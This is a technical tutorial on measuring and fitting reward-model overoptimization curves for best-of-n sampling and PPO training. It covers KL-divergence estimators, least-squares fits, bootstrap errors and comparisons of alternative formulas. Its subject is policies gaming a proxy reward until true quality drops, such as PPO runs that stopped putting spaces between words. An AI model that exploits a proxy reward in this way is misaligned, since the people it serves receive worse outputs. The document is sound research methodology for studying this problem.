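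The derivation treats every quantile as a different response. A response with probability 0.25 occupies a quarter of the scale, and moving within that quarter changes the quantile but not the text. The formula still counts this movement as divergence. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, and Beirami and colleagues use this idea to prove that the formula is an upper bound.

The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. Suppose the best answer to a prompt, by proxy score, has a probability of 0.25 under the initial policy. Best-of-n can raise that probability to at most 1, a factor of four, and it raises no other answer's probability by a larger factor. The true divergence therefore cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, for any n. At n = 256 the formula gives 4.55 nats, so the student would plot the point at d = 2.13 when it belongs at 1.18 or less.

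Averaging over prompts reduces the error. If a fifth of the prompts behave like this one and the formula holds for the rest, the average divergence at n = 256 is at most 0.8 × 4.55 + 0.2 × 1.39 = 3.92 nats, so d is at most 1.98 instead of the 2.13 the formula gives. The gold reward measured at each n is still correct, as are comparisons between proxies at the same n. But overestimating d makes the curve look flatter than it is and moves its peak to the right.

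Instruction datasets do contain such prompts. One that Coste and colleagues print from theirs asks for the name of a shape with five sides and five angles. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts including a question about the capital of France, and found that the formula's value was already well above the true one at n = 20. Their test was harsh because they selected either the most probable response or the shortest, and both rules favour answers that the model often repeats. A proxy that prefers long, detailed answers should select repeated answers less often.

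The student can check whether repeated responses matter by counting identical pairs within each prompt's pool. The fraction of pairs that match estimates the probability that two independent responses are identical, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times that probability. If one pair in a million matches, the error at n = 256 is at most 2 × 256 × 255/1,000,000 = 0.13 nats, which is small enough to ignore. At n = 2,048 the bound is 8.4 nats, more than the formula's value of 6.6, so the bound is no longer useful.

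When repeats are common, the simplest remedy is to drop the short-answer prompts, provided the student does so before looking at the gold scores. The alternative is the estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose. Let p be the selected response's probability under the initial policy and q = (1 − p)^n the chance that n draws all miss it. Then

KL estimate = q × (log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/p)

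For a response with negligible p, this reduces to the usual formula. For the answer with p = 0.25 at n = 256, q is nearly zero and the estimate is log 4, the correct value. You can average this quantity over the pool with the same weights w(i, n) used for gold scores. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the usual formula. Based on tens of thousands of numerical trials, they conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence.

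To use this estimator, the student has to save each response's log-probability under the actual sampling settings when generating it. Coste and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from the most likely tokens, which makes every response that can still be generated more probable than it would be under the model's raw output probabilities.

### The least-squares fit

The best-of-n formula looks nonlinear because it contains d², but it is linear in the two unknowns:

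R = alpha × d + beta × (−d²)

The student can therefore fit the curve by ordinary least squares, with d and −d² as predictor columns and no intercept. This requires no starting guess or iterative optimizer. The student must turn off the intercept that most regression software adds by default, because gold reward is zero at d = 0 by construction. The point at n = 1 has zeros in both columns, so including it changes neither coefficient.

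The solution is short enough to write out. Let S2, S3 and S4 be the sums of d², d³ and d⁴ over the measured values of n. Let A be the sum of d·R and B the sum of d²·R. Then

alpha = (S4·A − S3·B) / (S2·S4 − S3²)

beta = (S3·A − S2·B) / (S2·S4 − S3²)

If every point has an independent error with standard deviation s, the standard errors are

for alpha, s × √(S4 / (S2·S4 − S3²))

for beta, s × √(S2 / (S2·S4 − S3²))

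These depend only on the choice of n and on s, so the student can compute them before running anything.

Take the stronger of the two invented proxies from the previous section, with alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.15. Suppose the student measures n = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, with independent errors of 0.05 gold standard deviations. The eight distances give S2 = 17.95, S3 = 31.29 and S4 = 57.17, and the denominator is 47.16. The standard errors are

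alpha: 0.05 × √(57.17/47.16) = 0.055

beta: 0.05 × √(17.95/47.16) = 0.031

The fit determines alpha to within about 7 per cent and beta to within about 21 per cent. Their errors have a correlation of S3/√(S2·S4) = 0.98, so if the fit overestimates alpha, it almost certainly overestimates beta as well. This happens because, over the measured range, a steeper start with a stronger bend gives almost the same curve as a gentler start with a weaker bend.

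As a result, the data determine some combinations of the coefficients much better than others. The fitted gold reward at n = 256 is 1.02 with a standard error of only 0.036. The predicted height of the peak, alpha²/(4·beta), is 1.07 with a standard error of about 0.08. The location of the peak is much less certain. It is at d = 2.67, and its standard error is

2.67 × √(0.069² + 0.206² − 2 × 0.977 × 0.069 × 0.206) = 0.37

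where 0.069 and 0.206 are the relative errors in alpha and beta. One standard error either way runs from d = 2.30 to d = 3.04. Since n grows roughly as the exponential of d², this is a range in n from about 500 to 28,000, around a central estimate of 3,300. A student with this fit can report how much gold reward the proxy is able to deliver, but not how many samples it takes to get there.

Measuring further along the curve helps more than anything else. Adding the four points from n = 512 to n = 4,096, with the same errors, narrows the range to between about 1,400 and 8,500. These points also include many more of the responses that the proxy scores highest. The top 1 in 3,300 responses by proxy score supplies only about 7 per cent of the selections at n = 256, but 63 per cent at n = 3,300. An error that the proxy makes only on those responses would therefore barely affect the first eight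 points. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this and advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 is evidence that their proxies made no such errors, but a student's proxy still might.

It helps to plot R/d against d alongside the fit. Under the published formula, this plot is a straight line with intercept alpha and slope −beta, which is easier to judge by eye than a parabola. The fit itself should still use R, because dividing by a small d magnifies the errors at small n. A later section covers whether another formula fits the same points better.

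### Errors from one pool are not independent

The calculation above assumed independent errors, as if the student had drawn a new pool for every n. In practice the student estimates every point from the same pool, so the errors are correlated. For example, if the response the proxy scores highest for some prompt happens to be very good, it raises the estimates at n = 128, 256 and 512.

For a large pool, the overlap in the weights shows how strong this link is. Counting only the scatter in gold scores within prompts, the errors at n and m have a correlation of

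√((2n − 1)(2m − 1)) / (n + m − 1)

which is between 0.92 and 0.94 for neighbouring points on a grid of powers of two. Differences between prompts strengthen the link further.

Correlated errors make a fitted curve look more accurate than it is. The points move up and down together, so they lie close to some smooth curve even when that curve is wrong. Regression software estimates the noise from the points' distances to the fitted line, so it underestimates the error. Suppose the eight points in the example each have an error of 0.05, now correlated as above. The true standard errors rise to about 0.09 for alpha and 0.045 for beta, but the software would typically report about 0.02 and 0.01. For the same reason, an R² of 0.99 doesn't show that the curve is right. Adding values of n between the existing ones makes the underestimate worse, because the software treats them as independent data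 although they come from the same pool.

The remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of measurement, because prompts are independent of one another and each has its own pool. Shah and Li state that in best-of-n evaluation generally, candidates from one pool cannot serve as independent replicates, so any resampling must take whole units. Other evaluations of language models follow the same practice. For example, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) clusters its error bars by test item because results within an item depend on each other.

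For a single point on the curve, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt gains divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For alpha, beta and the peak, the standard method is the bootstrap. It randomly draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the refitted values estimates the uncertainty in each quantity.

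```
# weights w(i, n) as defined above; P prompts, N responses each
for each prompt p:
    sort its responses by proxy score, lowest first
    for each n in grid:
        G[p, n] = sum over i of w(i, n) * gold[p, i]
    for each n in grid:
        H[p, n] = (G[p, n] - mean(gold[p])) / gold_sd

alpha, beta = fit(average of H over all prompts)

repeat 2000 times:
    rows = P prompts drawn at random with replacement
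    a, b = fit(average of H over rows)
    save a, b, and a / (2 * b) if b > 0

report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a and b
report the share of repeats with b <= 0
```

Most of the computation goes into the table H, which only needs to be computed once. With 200 prompts and eight values of n, H has 1,600 entries, and 2,000 refits take very little time.

Each draw must include a prompt's whole row to preserve the link between results at different values of n. Resampling the responses within a prompt as well is unnecessary, because the variation between prompts already includes the random variation in each prompt's pool of responses. It is also harmful, because it can duplicate or drop the few top-ranked responses. The code above holds the standard deviation of the gold scores fixed, which treats the unit of measurement as known. If beta is zero or negative in a repeat, the fitted curve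 has no peak. The student should report the number of such repeats rather than silently discard them, because they are evidence that the data are compatible with a curve that never turns down.

Estimating the fall by subtracting the last point of a noisy curve from its highest point gives a positive number even when the true curve is flat. One solution is to choose the peak using half of the prompts and measure the fall on the other half. Gui and colleagues instead widen the interval for the fall to allow for the choice of peak. In one of their experiments, a reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. An interval that allows for the choice of peak and still excludes zero is good evidence of overoptimization, and it requires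 no formula for the curve.

The bootstrap interval accounts for the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, but not for variation in training the proxy. A second proxy trained with another seed may differ by more than the interval suggests. When two proxies score the same pool of responses, the student should use the same resampled prompts for both and record the difference between their coefficients in each resample, because much of the error is shared and cancels.

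### A reference slope for checking the result

A simple model predicts how steep the curve should be before the student fits anything. Suppose that, among the responses to one prompt, gold and proxy scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation rho. A response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected gold score of rho × z standard deviations above average. Best-of-n selects the largest of n normal draws by proxy score, so

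expected gain in gold reward = rho × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is nearly proportional to d:

| n | Expected maximum | d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.90 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 1.33 |

Under this model the gold-reward curve is almost a straight line with a slope of about 1.3·rho. The slope divided by rho rises slowly towards √2, the limit given by Aouad and colleagues, so fitting the published formula would give a beta slightly below zero. A beta that is positive by several bootstrap standard errors is therefore a real departure from the Gaussian model.

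In the first section's example, where the noise variance was a third of the gold variance, rho is √0.75 ≈ 0.87 and the slope is about 1.13. Gui and colleagues prove that independent Gaussian noise cannot make the curve turn down, even when the gold scores are not Gaussian.

To use the check, the student computes the correlation between gold and proxy scores within each prompt and averages it over prompts. The gain at n = 2 should be close to 0.56 times this average. In the invented example with alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.15, the gain at n = 2 is 0.32, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. If the measured correlation is 0.3 instead, the units or the sorting are probably wrong. A slope near 1.3 from a proxy that barely beats chance on validation comparisons is a typical sign that the code sorted by gold score.

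Points at large n can depart from the line even with a perfect proxy, because real gold scores tend to have a longer tail on the low side. Skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22 across the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. With a short upper tail, there are few exceptional responses to find, so gains diminish as n grows.

The student can measure this effect directly by sorting the pool by gold score and running the same estimator. The resulting curve is the highest that any proxy could achieve on this pool. Errors in the proxy don't affect the beta fitted to this curve, so it is a better baseline than zero for judging the proxy's own beta. The curve can flatten but never fall, so a true decline in gold reward must come from the proxy.

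The reference slope assumes that the unit of gold reward is the standard deviation among responses to a single prompt. Normalizing over all prompts together adds the differences between prompts, which makes the unit larger and the slope smaller:

slope ≈ 1.3 × rho × (standard deviation within prompts) / (standard deviation over all responses)

For example, if the prompts' average scores vary as much as the responses to a single prompt do, the total variance is twice the variance within prompts. The slope then falls by a factor of √2, from 1.3·rho to 0.92·rho. If rho is 0.6, two students would report initial slopes of 0.78 and 0.55 from the same data, depending on which standard deviation they used. Saving both standard deviations with the response pool lets a reader convert one slope into the other.

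## Measuring and fitting the reinforcement learning curve

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the response pool, because every point on its curve comes from a policy with different weights, which has to generate its own responses. No formula gives that policy's distance from the initial policy, so the student has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. The distances are also much larger and can exceed 100 nats in a PPO run.

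The points also depend on one another. Each checkpoint continues training from the one before, so if the policy starts to overuse a phrase that the proxy overrates, later checkpoints usually overuse it too. A single run is one of many paths training could have taken, so measuring how much those paths differ requires repeated runs.

### From a training run to a curve

To produce one curve, the student

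1. trains the policy with PPO against one proxy, without a KL penalty, and saves checkpoints evenly spaced in d,
2. samples one fresh response from each checkpoint to every held-out prompt,
3. computes each response's log-probability under the checkpoint and under the initial policy, and estimates the KL divergence per response,
4. scores the responses with both reward models,
5. averages over prompts, subtracts the initial policy's mean gold score and divides by the gold standard deviation,
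6. fits alpha and beta,
7. repeats the whole run with other random seeds.

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at a fixed step interval are roughly evenly spaced in d. For example, if a run reaches 100 nats after 3,000 steps, a checkpoint every 150 steps gives 20 points about 0.5 apart in d. Spacing the same 20 points evenly in KL would leave none below d = 2.2 and put half of them beyond d = 7.

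Policies move away from their starting point at different rates in different runs. Coste and colleagues ran PPO against their 1.3B proxies for 6,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000 because optimization was slower. In the original experiment, the 6B policy covered less distance per step than the 1.2B policy. Runs being compared should therefore stop at the same distance, however many steps that takes.

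The distance d is the square root of the average KL divergence over prompts. Taking the root for each prompt and then averaging gives a smaller number. If half the prompts are at 10 nats and half at 70, the correct d is √40 = 6.32, but the average of the roots is 5.76.

Training takes most of the compute. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarization, and each of their PPO runs generated a million short summaries. Storage also adds up, since 20 checkpoints of a 1.4B-parameter policy take 56 GB per seed at two bytes per parameter. The student can save space by sampling responses from each checkpoint as soon as it is saved, storing the text and log-probabilities, and then deleting the weights.

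The number of seeds needed seems to vary between published experiments. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds for their main comparison and saw so little variation that they used one elsewhere. Huang and colleagues used four seeds. Two of their runs with 1B models ended at about 50 and 85 nats and overoptimized so badly that GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. One policy had started leaving out the spaces between words. Changing the seed also changed the reward model and the initial policy, which may explain part of the larger spread.

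The bootstrap over prompts measures evaluation error within a run but misses variation between runs. The student should fit each run separately and report both coefficients for each. With three runs, a 95 per cent interval for the average coefficient extends 2.5 standard deviations either side. With five runs, it extends only 1.2, so the fourth and fifth seeds are more useful than extra checkpoints.

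### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

For a given response, let L be the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the initial policy. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so L is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. The KL divergence is the average of L over responses sampled from the optimized policy.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three quantities that a program can average over samples:

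k1 = L

k2 = L²/2

k3 = exp(−L) − 1 + L

The estimator k1 is unbiased but often negative for single samples, although the divergence itself is never negative. The estimator k2 uses a square, so it is never negative, but it is biased. For k3, Schulman added a term to k1 that has mean zero and tends to offset k1's fluctuations, so k3 is unbiased and never negative.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the optimized policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The true KL divergence is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.0201 nats.

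| Illustrative case | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for response A | 0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| Value for response B | −0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| Average under the optimized policy | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |
| Standard deviation | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

All three averages are close to the true value, but the standard deviation of k1 is ten times that value. On this evidence, k3 looks like the obvious choice, and Schulman recommends it.

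That advice does not carry over to long PPO runs. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance, at divergences of 0.005 and 0.5 nats. For such a pair with true divergence K, k1 has standard deviation √(2K), k2 has bias K²/2, and k3 has standard deviation √(exp(2K) − 1 − 2K). These expressions reproduce Schulman's numbers and also work at 40 nats. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of the true divergence:

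| True KL (nats) | Spread of k1 | Bias of k2 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 20 | 9.1 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

At 40 nats the ranking has reversed. The spread of k1 is now a fifth of the true value, while k2 averages 840 nats. k2 would be far too high here even without normal distributions, because the average of a square is never below the square of the average, so k2 for whole responses averages at least K²/2, or 800 nats. k3 is unreliable because exp(−L) averages 1 only because of extremely rare responses with huge values. A sample without any of these responses gives an estimate about 1 nat too low, and a sample with one gives an estimate that is far too high.

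Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) saw this with real text in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the starting model on 512 prompts. The true value was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 for whole responses averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the bias in k3 to numerical instability.

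Their own estimator does better than either. It computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a response, then adds up these values. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative. Its standard deviation was 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of responses would give. This method adds little computation because both models calculate these distributions anyway.

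Many training libraries apply k1, k2 or k3 to each token and add up the results. The sum equals the value for the whole response with k1, but not with k3. Summing k3 over tokens is usually much more stable than applying it to the whole response, because the probability ratio for one token is closer to 1. Summing k2 over tokens reduces its bias but does not remove it. A divergence of 40 nats over 64 tokens averages 0.63 nats per token, which is more than in Schulman's second test, where k2 was 25 per cent too high.

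This matters for comparisons with published curves because Coste and colleagues plotted their PPO results using k2. It is unclear from their formula whether the log-ratio is for a token or a whole response. If it is for a whole response, a value of 150 on their horizontal axis corresponds to only about 16 nats under the normal model. The peaks on those plots are therefore a poor guide to where a student's own peak should be.

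The noise in an unbiased estimator hardly affects the fit. In the normal model, the error in d from N responses is about 0.7/√N at any distance, or 0.02 with 1,000 prompts. Because the gold-reward curve is nearly flat over most of its length, an error of that size in d changes the fitted height by only a few thousandths of a gold standard deviation, compared with an error of around 0.03 in the gold reward itself. The exact per-token method is the best choice, especially near the start of training, but k1 is good enough later.

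### Settings that change the measured divergence

A quick test of the code is to run the estimator on the initial policy against itself, which should give zero for every value of L. A common reason for a nonzero result is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues disable it because it makes log-probabilities irreproducible and the KL penalty unreliable.

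The log-probabilities must also describe the distribution that generated the text. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a program samples at 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at 1.0, the average of L no longer estimates a KL divergence. If sampling is restricted to the most likely tokens, the initial policy gives zero probability to every token outside its list, and the divergence is infinite if the optimized policy uses one of them. The student should therefore sample from all tokens during evaluation, as Coste and colleagues did during PPO training.

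The sum of log-ratios has to include the end-of-text marker and stop there, or it will count text that neither reward model scores. Huang and colleagues always generated 53 tokens, then replaced everything after the first end-of-text marker with padding. They also advise against using the same token for padding and the end of the text, because training would then ignore the end marker, the policy would never learn to stop, and the longer responses would add divergence.

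Huang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with −1 for any response with no end marker. The policy then optimizes the proxy plus a rule about finishing within the length limit, so the student should record how many responses reach that limit. Their code can also divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This made the summaries shorter, which can itself change the divergence per response. A student who varies the proxy should keep these settings fixed.

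### Fitting the logarithmic form

The reinforcement learning formula is linear in its two coefficients:

R = alpha × d + beta × (−d·log d)

Ordinary least squares with columns d and −d·log d and no intercept therefore gives the fit directly. The solution given for best-of-n still applies, with d·log d replacing d² in every sum.

Small errors in beta move the peak a long way. The table uses an invented alpha of 0.5 and changes beta by 10 per cent in each direction:

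| beta (illustrative) | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1575 | 8.80 | 77 | 1.39 |
| 0.175 | 6.41 | 41 | 1.12 |
| 0.1925 | 4.94 | 24 | 0.95 |

Even rounding can change the implied peak, which falls at 20 nats if a student writes beta as 0.2 instead of 0.175. It is safer to give three significant figures and report the peak separately.

In a real fit, the estimated peak is less fragile than the table suggests, because errors in alpha and beta tend to move together and partly cancel in the ratio alpha/beta. Suppose the student measures ten checkpoints, at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, with independent errors of 0.05 gold standard deviations. The standard error of beta is 0.0077, or 4.4 per cent, and its error has a correlation of 0.99 with the error in alpha. The peak's one-standard-error range is then 38 to 44 nats. If the run ends at d = 5, before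 the peak, the range from ten evenly spaced checkpoints widens to 31 to 54 nats. The student should therefore train well past the peak, and should never combine an alpha from one fit with a beta from another. These ranges cover evaluation noise only, and a second seed may peak well outside them.

The formula's infinite slope at the origin is a smaller problem than measurement error. With alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.175, gold reward per unit of distance exceeds the theoretical limit of about 1.41 only below d = 0.005. At a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard error of k1 with 1,000 responses is more than half the true value, and a negative estimate has no real square root.

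Early checkpoints have little influence on an unweighted fit that extends to large d, because both regression columns, d and d log d, are close to zero at those checkpoints. They matter much more on a plot of R/d, which for this formula is a straight line against log d rather than d.

A sensible rule is to fit only checkpoints with d of at least 1, show the earlier ones on the plot, and then refit with them included. If either coefficient changes by more than its standard error, the student should report both fits. Both fits should exclude the initial policy, because most software cannot evaluate 0 × log 0.

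### Alpha depends on the unit of distance

Some programs report KL divergence per token instead of per response, and this changes alpha in an unexpected way. Let x be the distance in the new unit, with d = c·x. Substituting into the formula gives

R = c·x × (alpha − beta·log(c·x)) = x × (c(alpha − beta·log c) − c·beta·log x)

The new beta is c·beta, but the new alpha is c(alpha − beta·log c), which depends on the old beta as well. For 64-token responses, the divergence per response is 64 times the divergence per token, so c = √64 = 8. Two invented proxies with the same alpha then look quite different:

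| Illustrative proxy | alpha, per response | beta, per response | alpha, per token | beta, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.5 | 0.175 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Stronger | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 1.12 |

The curves have not changed, and their peaks are still at 41 and 171 nats per response, but a student working in per-token units would find that alpha rises with proxy quality.

Gao and colleagues were able to use one alpha for every proxy size. Since alpha is the gold reward at d = 1, all their fitted curves pass through the same point at 1 nat per response. For these responses, x = 1 in per-token units corresponds to 64 nats per response, where the curves have already separated, so their alphas differ. A constant alpha can therefore hold in only one unit, and a varying alpha in another unit does not contradict the original result. This problem does not arise with best-of-n, because changing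 units turns alpha into c·alpha, so proxies that shared an alpha still do.

Converting between divergence per response and divergence per token works only if response length stays the same during training. In the samples Coste and colleagues print, policies trained with PPO against a single proxy wrote very long, repetitive answers. If answers grow longer during training, dividing by length shrinks the later distances more than the earlier ones, and no single value of c can undo that. The student should save the divergence per response along with the average length.

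Writing log KL in place of log d halves beta and leaves alpha unchanged, because log KL is twice log d.

### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point from the reward during training. In the original experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably increase the gold reward. The run settled earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

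The point where a penalized run should settle can be estimated roughly from the proxy reward's slope. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows about linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the reward equals a·d, one more nat adds about a/(2d), and the policy stops moving when this gain falls to the penalty, at d = a/(2 × penalty). With an illustrative a of 1, a penalty of 0.2 stops the policy at d = 2.5, or about 6 nats. A penalty of 0.01 would let it continue to d = 50, or 2,500 nats, which is farther than most runs go. Doubling the scale of the proxy's scores doubles the d at which the policy stops, so a penalty copied from another paper may have a very different effect.

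Coste and colleagues found a similarly large difference between the two values. With 25 per cent of labels flipped, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. A penalty of 0.01 was enough when they combined five proxies, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. For the single proxy, 0.01 gave the best final gold reward of the penalties they tried, though it did not prevent the decline. This fits the early-stopping account if 0.2 halted the policy well before its peak, but does not confirm it, because they compared final scores rather than gold reward at equal distances.

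The effect also depends on how the code applies the penalty, so a penalty of 0.05 can have different effects in different libraries. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, using either k1 or k3 as the penalty and placing it in either the reward or the training loss. Only subtracting k1 from the reward gave a gradient that was correct on average, and training was stable. Placing k1 directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it does not restrain the policy, and it made some runs unstable. The gradient with k3 was biased in both places, but training collapsed only when k3 was in the reward and remained stable when it was in the loss. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiments did not measure the effect on gold reward.

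The best KL penalty for fitting a curve is zero, because a penalized run collects many checkpoints at nearly the same distance, and these contain little information about how the curve bends. Without the penalty, PPO's limit on each update still slows the growth of the divergence. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. A student with spare compute can test the early-stopping result by plotting gold reward against d for a penalized run and an unpenalized one. The two runs should have the same gold reward at equal d.

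### Tilting a response pool instead of training

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and a stored response pool can approximate it without any training. The solution multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(t × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where t is one divided by the penalty. This is called exponential tilting. Aouad and colleagues applied it to pools of 8,192 responses per prompt as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Each of the S responses in a pool starts with probability 1/S, so response i receives the weight

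w(i) = exp(t × proxy score of i) / (sum of exp(t × proxy score) over the pool)

Gold reward is the weighted average of the gold scores. The divergence needs no sampling estimate, because on the pool it is exactly

KL = log S + (sum of w(i) × log w(i))

The four-response pool from the previous section can serve as an example. Its gold scores are −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, in order of proxy score, and suppose the proxy scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

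| t (illustrative) | Weights | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Very large | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | 0.13 |

Gold reward rises and then falls as t increases. The calculation takes a few lines of code. Unlike best-of-n, tilting uses the sizes of the proxy scores as well as their order, so one response with an extreme score can get most of the weight. The same t also applies more optimization pressure when a proxy's scores are more spread out, so the student should compare proxies at equal KL. Within one curve, the student uses the same t for every prompt and averages the divergences over prompts before taking the square root.

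The last row of the table shows the method's limit. The divergence cannot exceed log S, which it reaches when all the weight is on one response. This maximum is 8.3 nats for 4,096 responses and 9.0 nats (d = 3) for 8,192. Reaching the illustrative peak at 41 nats would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ responses per prompt. Results become unreliable before the divergence reaches its maximum, because a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight.

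Tilting therefore cannot test the PPO formula at the large distances where PPO curves turn down. It also raises the proxy score more than training does for the same KL divergence, since no other weighting of the pool achieves a higher average proxy score at that KL. PPO training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward, so coefficients from a tilted curve are not estimates of PPO coefficients. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

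## Testing whether the published form fits better than others

R² is the share of the variation in a set of points that a fitted curve accounts for. A gold-reward curve bends only once, so the published formula and its rivals can all easily reach an R² of 0.99. Aouad and colleagues compared laws for the quantity of preference data and got 0.992 and 0.990 from two rivals that a statistical test could not distinguish. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trains policies against language-model judges, describes its scaling fits as descriptive. Because a high R² doesn't show that the published formula fits better than its rivals, the student has to fit the rivals to the same points.

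### Six formulas to compare

Each of these formulas gives zero gold reward at d = 0:

| Name | Formula for R | Coefficients | Can it turn down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a·d | 1 | No |
| Quadratic in d (published, best-of-n) | a·d − b·d² | 2 | Yes |
| Quadratic in KL | a·d² − b·d⁴ | 2 | Yes |
| Logarithmic (published, reinforcement learning) | a·d − b·d·log d | 2 | Yes |
| Power law | a·d^p | 2 | No |
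| Rise to a plateau | L·(1 − exp(−d/t)) | 2 | No |

The straight line is roughly what the Gaussian model of best-of-n predicts. In the power law and the plateau, the gains from optimizing the proxy shrink but never reverse, so if either fits as well as the published formula, the data do not establish overoptimization. The quadratic in KL tests the choice of d as the horizontal axis. Plotted against d, this quadratic starts out flat, whereas gold reward should start rising at once.

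The first four formulas are linear in their coefficients, so the least-squares method from the earlier sections fits them directly. For the other two, the student can try a fine grid of values for p or t, solve for the remaining coefficient exactly at each one, and keep the best fit. This avoids a problem that Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found with five-coefficient laws for training loss. On four published datasets, the standard search ended with a fitting error between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible.

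More flexible formulas are of little use here. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a chain of smoothly joined power laws, which needs six coefficients for a single joint. They note that it can follow any smooth curve if it has enough joints, so they judged it by how well it predicted points left out of the fit. After fitting six coefficients, a student with eight values of n would have almost no points left for that test.

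### Fitting all six to a curve with a known answer

Take the stronger of the two invented proxies, with alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.15, and compute its exact best-of-n curve at n = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. There is no noise, and the quadratic in d is the true formula. The table shows how closely each formula can follow these eight points, and what each fit then predicts at n = 4,096:

| Formula (illustrative fit) | Root-mean-square gap | Largest gap | R² | Prediction at n = 4,096 |
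|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in d (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Rise to a plateau | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.999 | 1.15 |
| Logarithmic | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.994 | 1.20 |
| Power law | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.988 | 1.24 |
| Straight line | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.859 | 1.46 |
| Quadratic in KL | 0.118 | 0.208 | 0.732 | −0.31 |

Three wrong formulas reach an R² of about 0.99 or more. Each misses the curve by less than a realistic student error of 0.05 gold standard deviations per point. The plateau formula, which never falls, comes closest. Regression software can inflate R² further, because many packages measure it from zero instead of from the mean when the fit has no intercept. Measured that way, the logarithmic form has an R² of 0.9995.

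The logarithmic fit has alpha = 0.6445 and beta = 0.2025, so it peaks at 79 nats, which best-of-n would need more than 10³⁴ samples per prompt to reach. The true peak is at 7.1 nats, or about n = 3,300. A student could not tell the two curves apart using data up to n = 256, yet they imply very different stopping points.

Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models that fit the same data about equally well. In their synthetic example, two fits of the same formula were both within 1 per cent of the lowest fitting error, but at 300 times the scale of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. The estimates could differ even more when a student compares several formulas.

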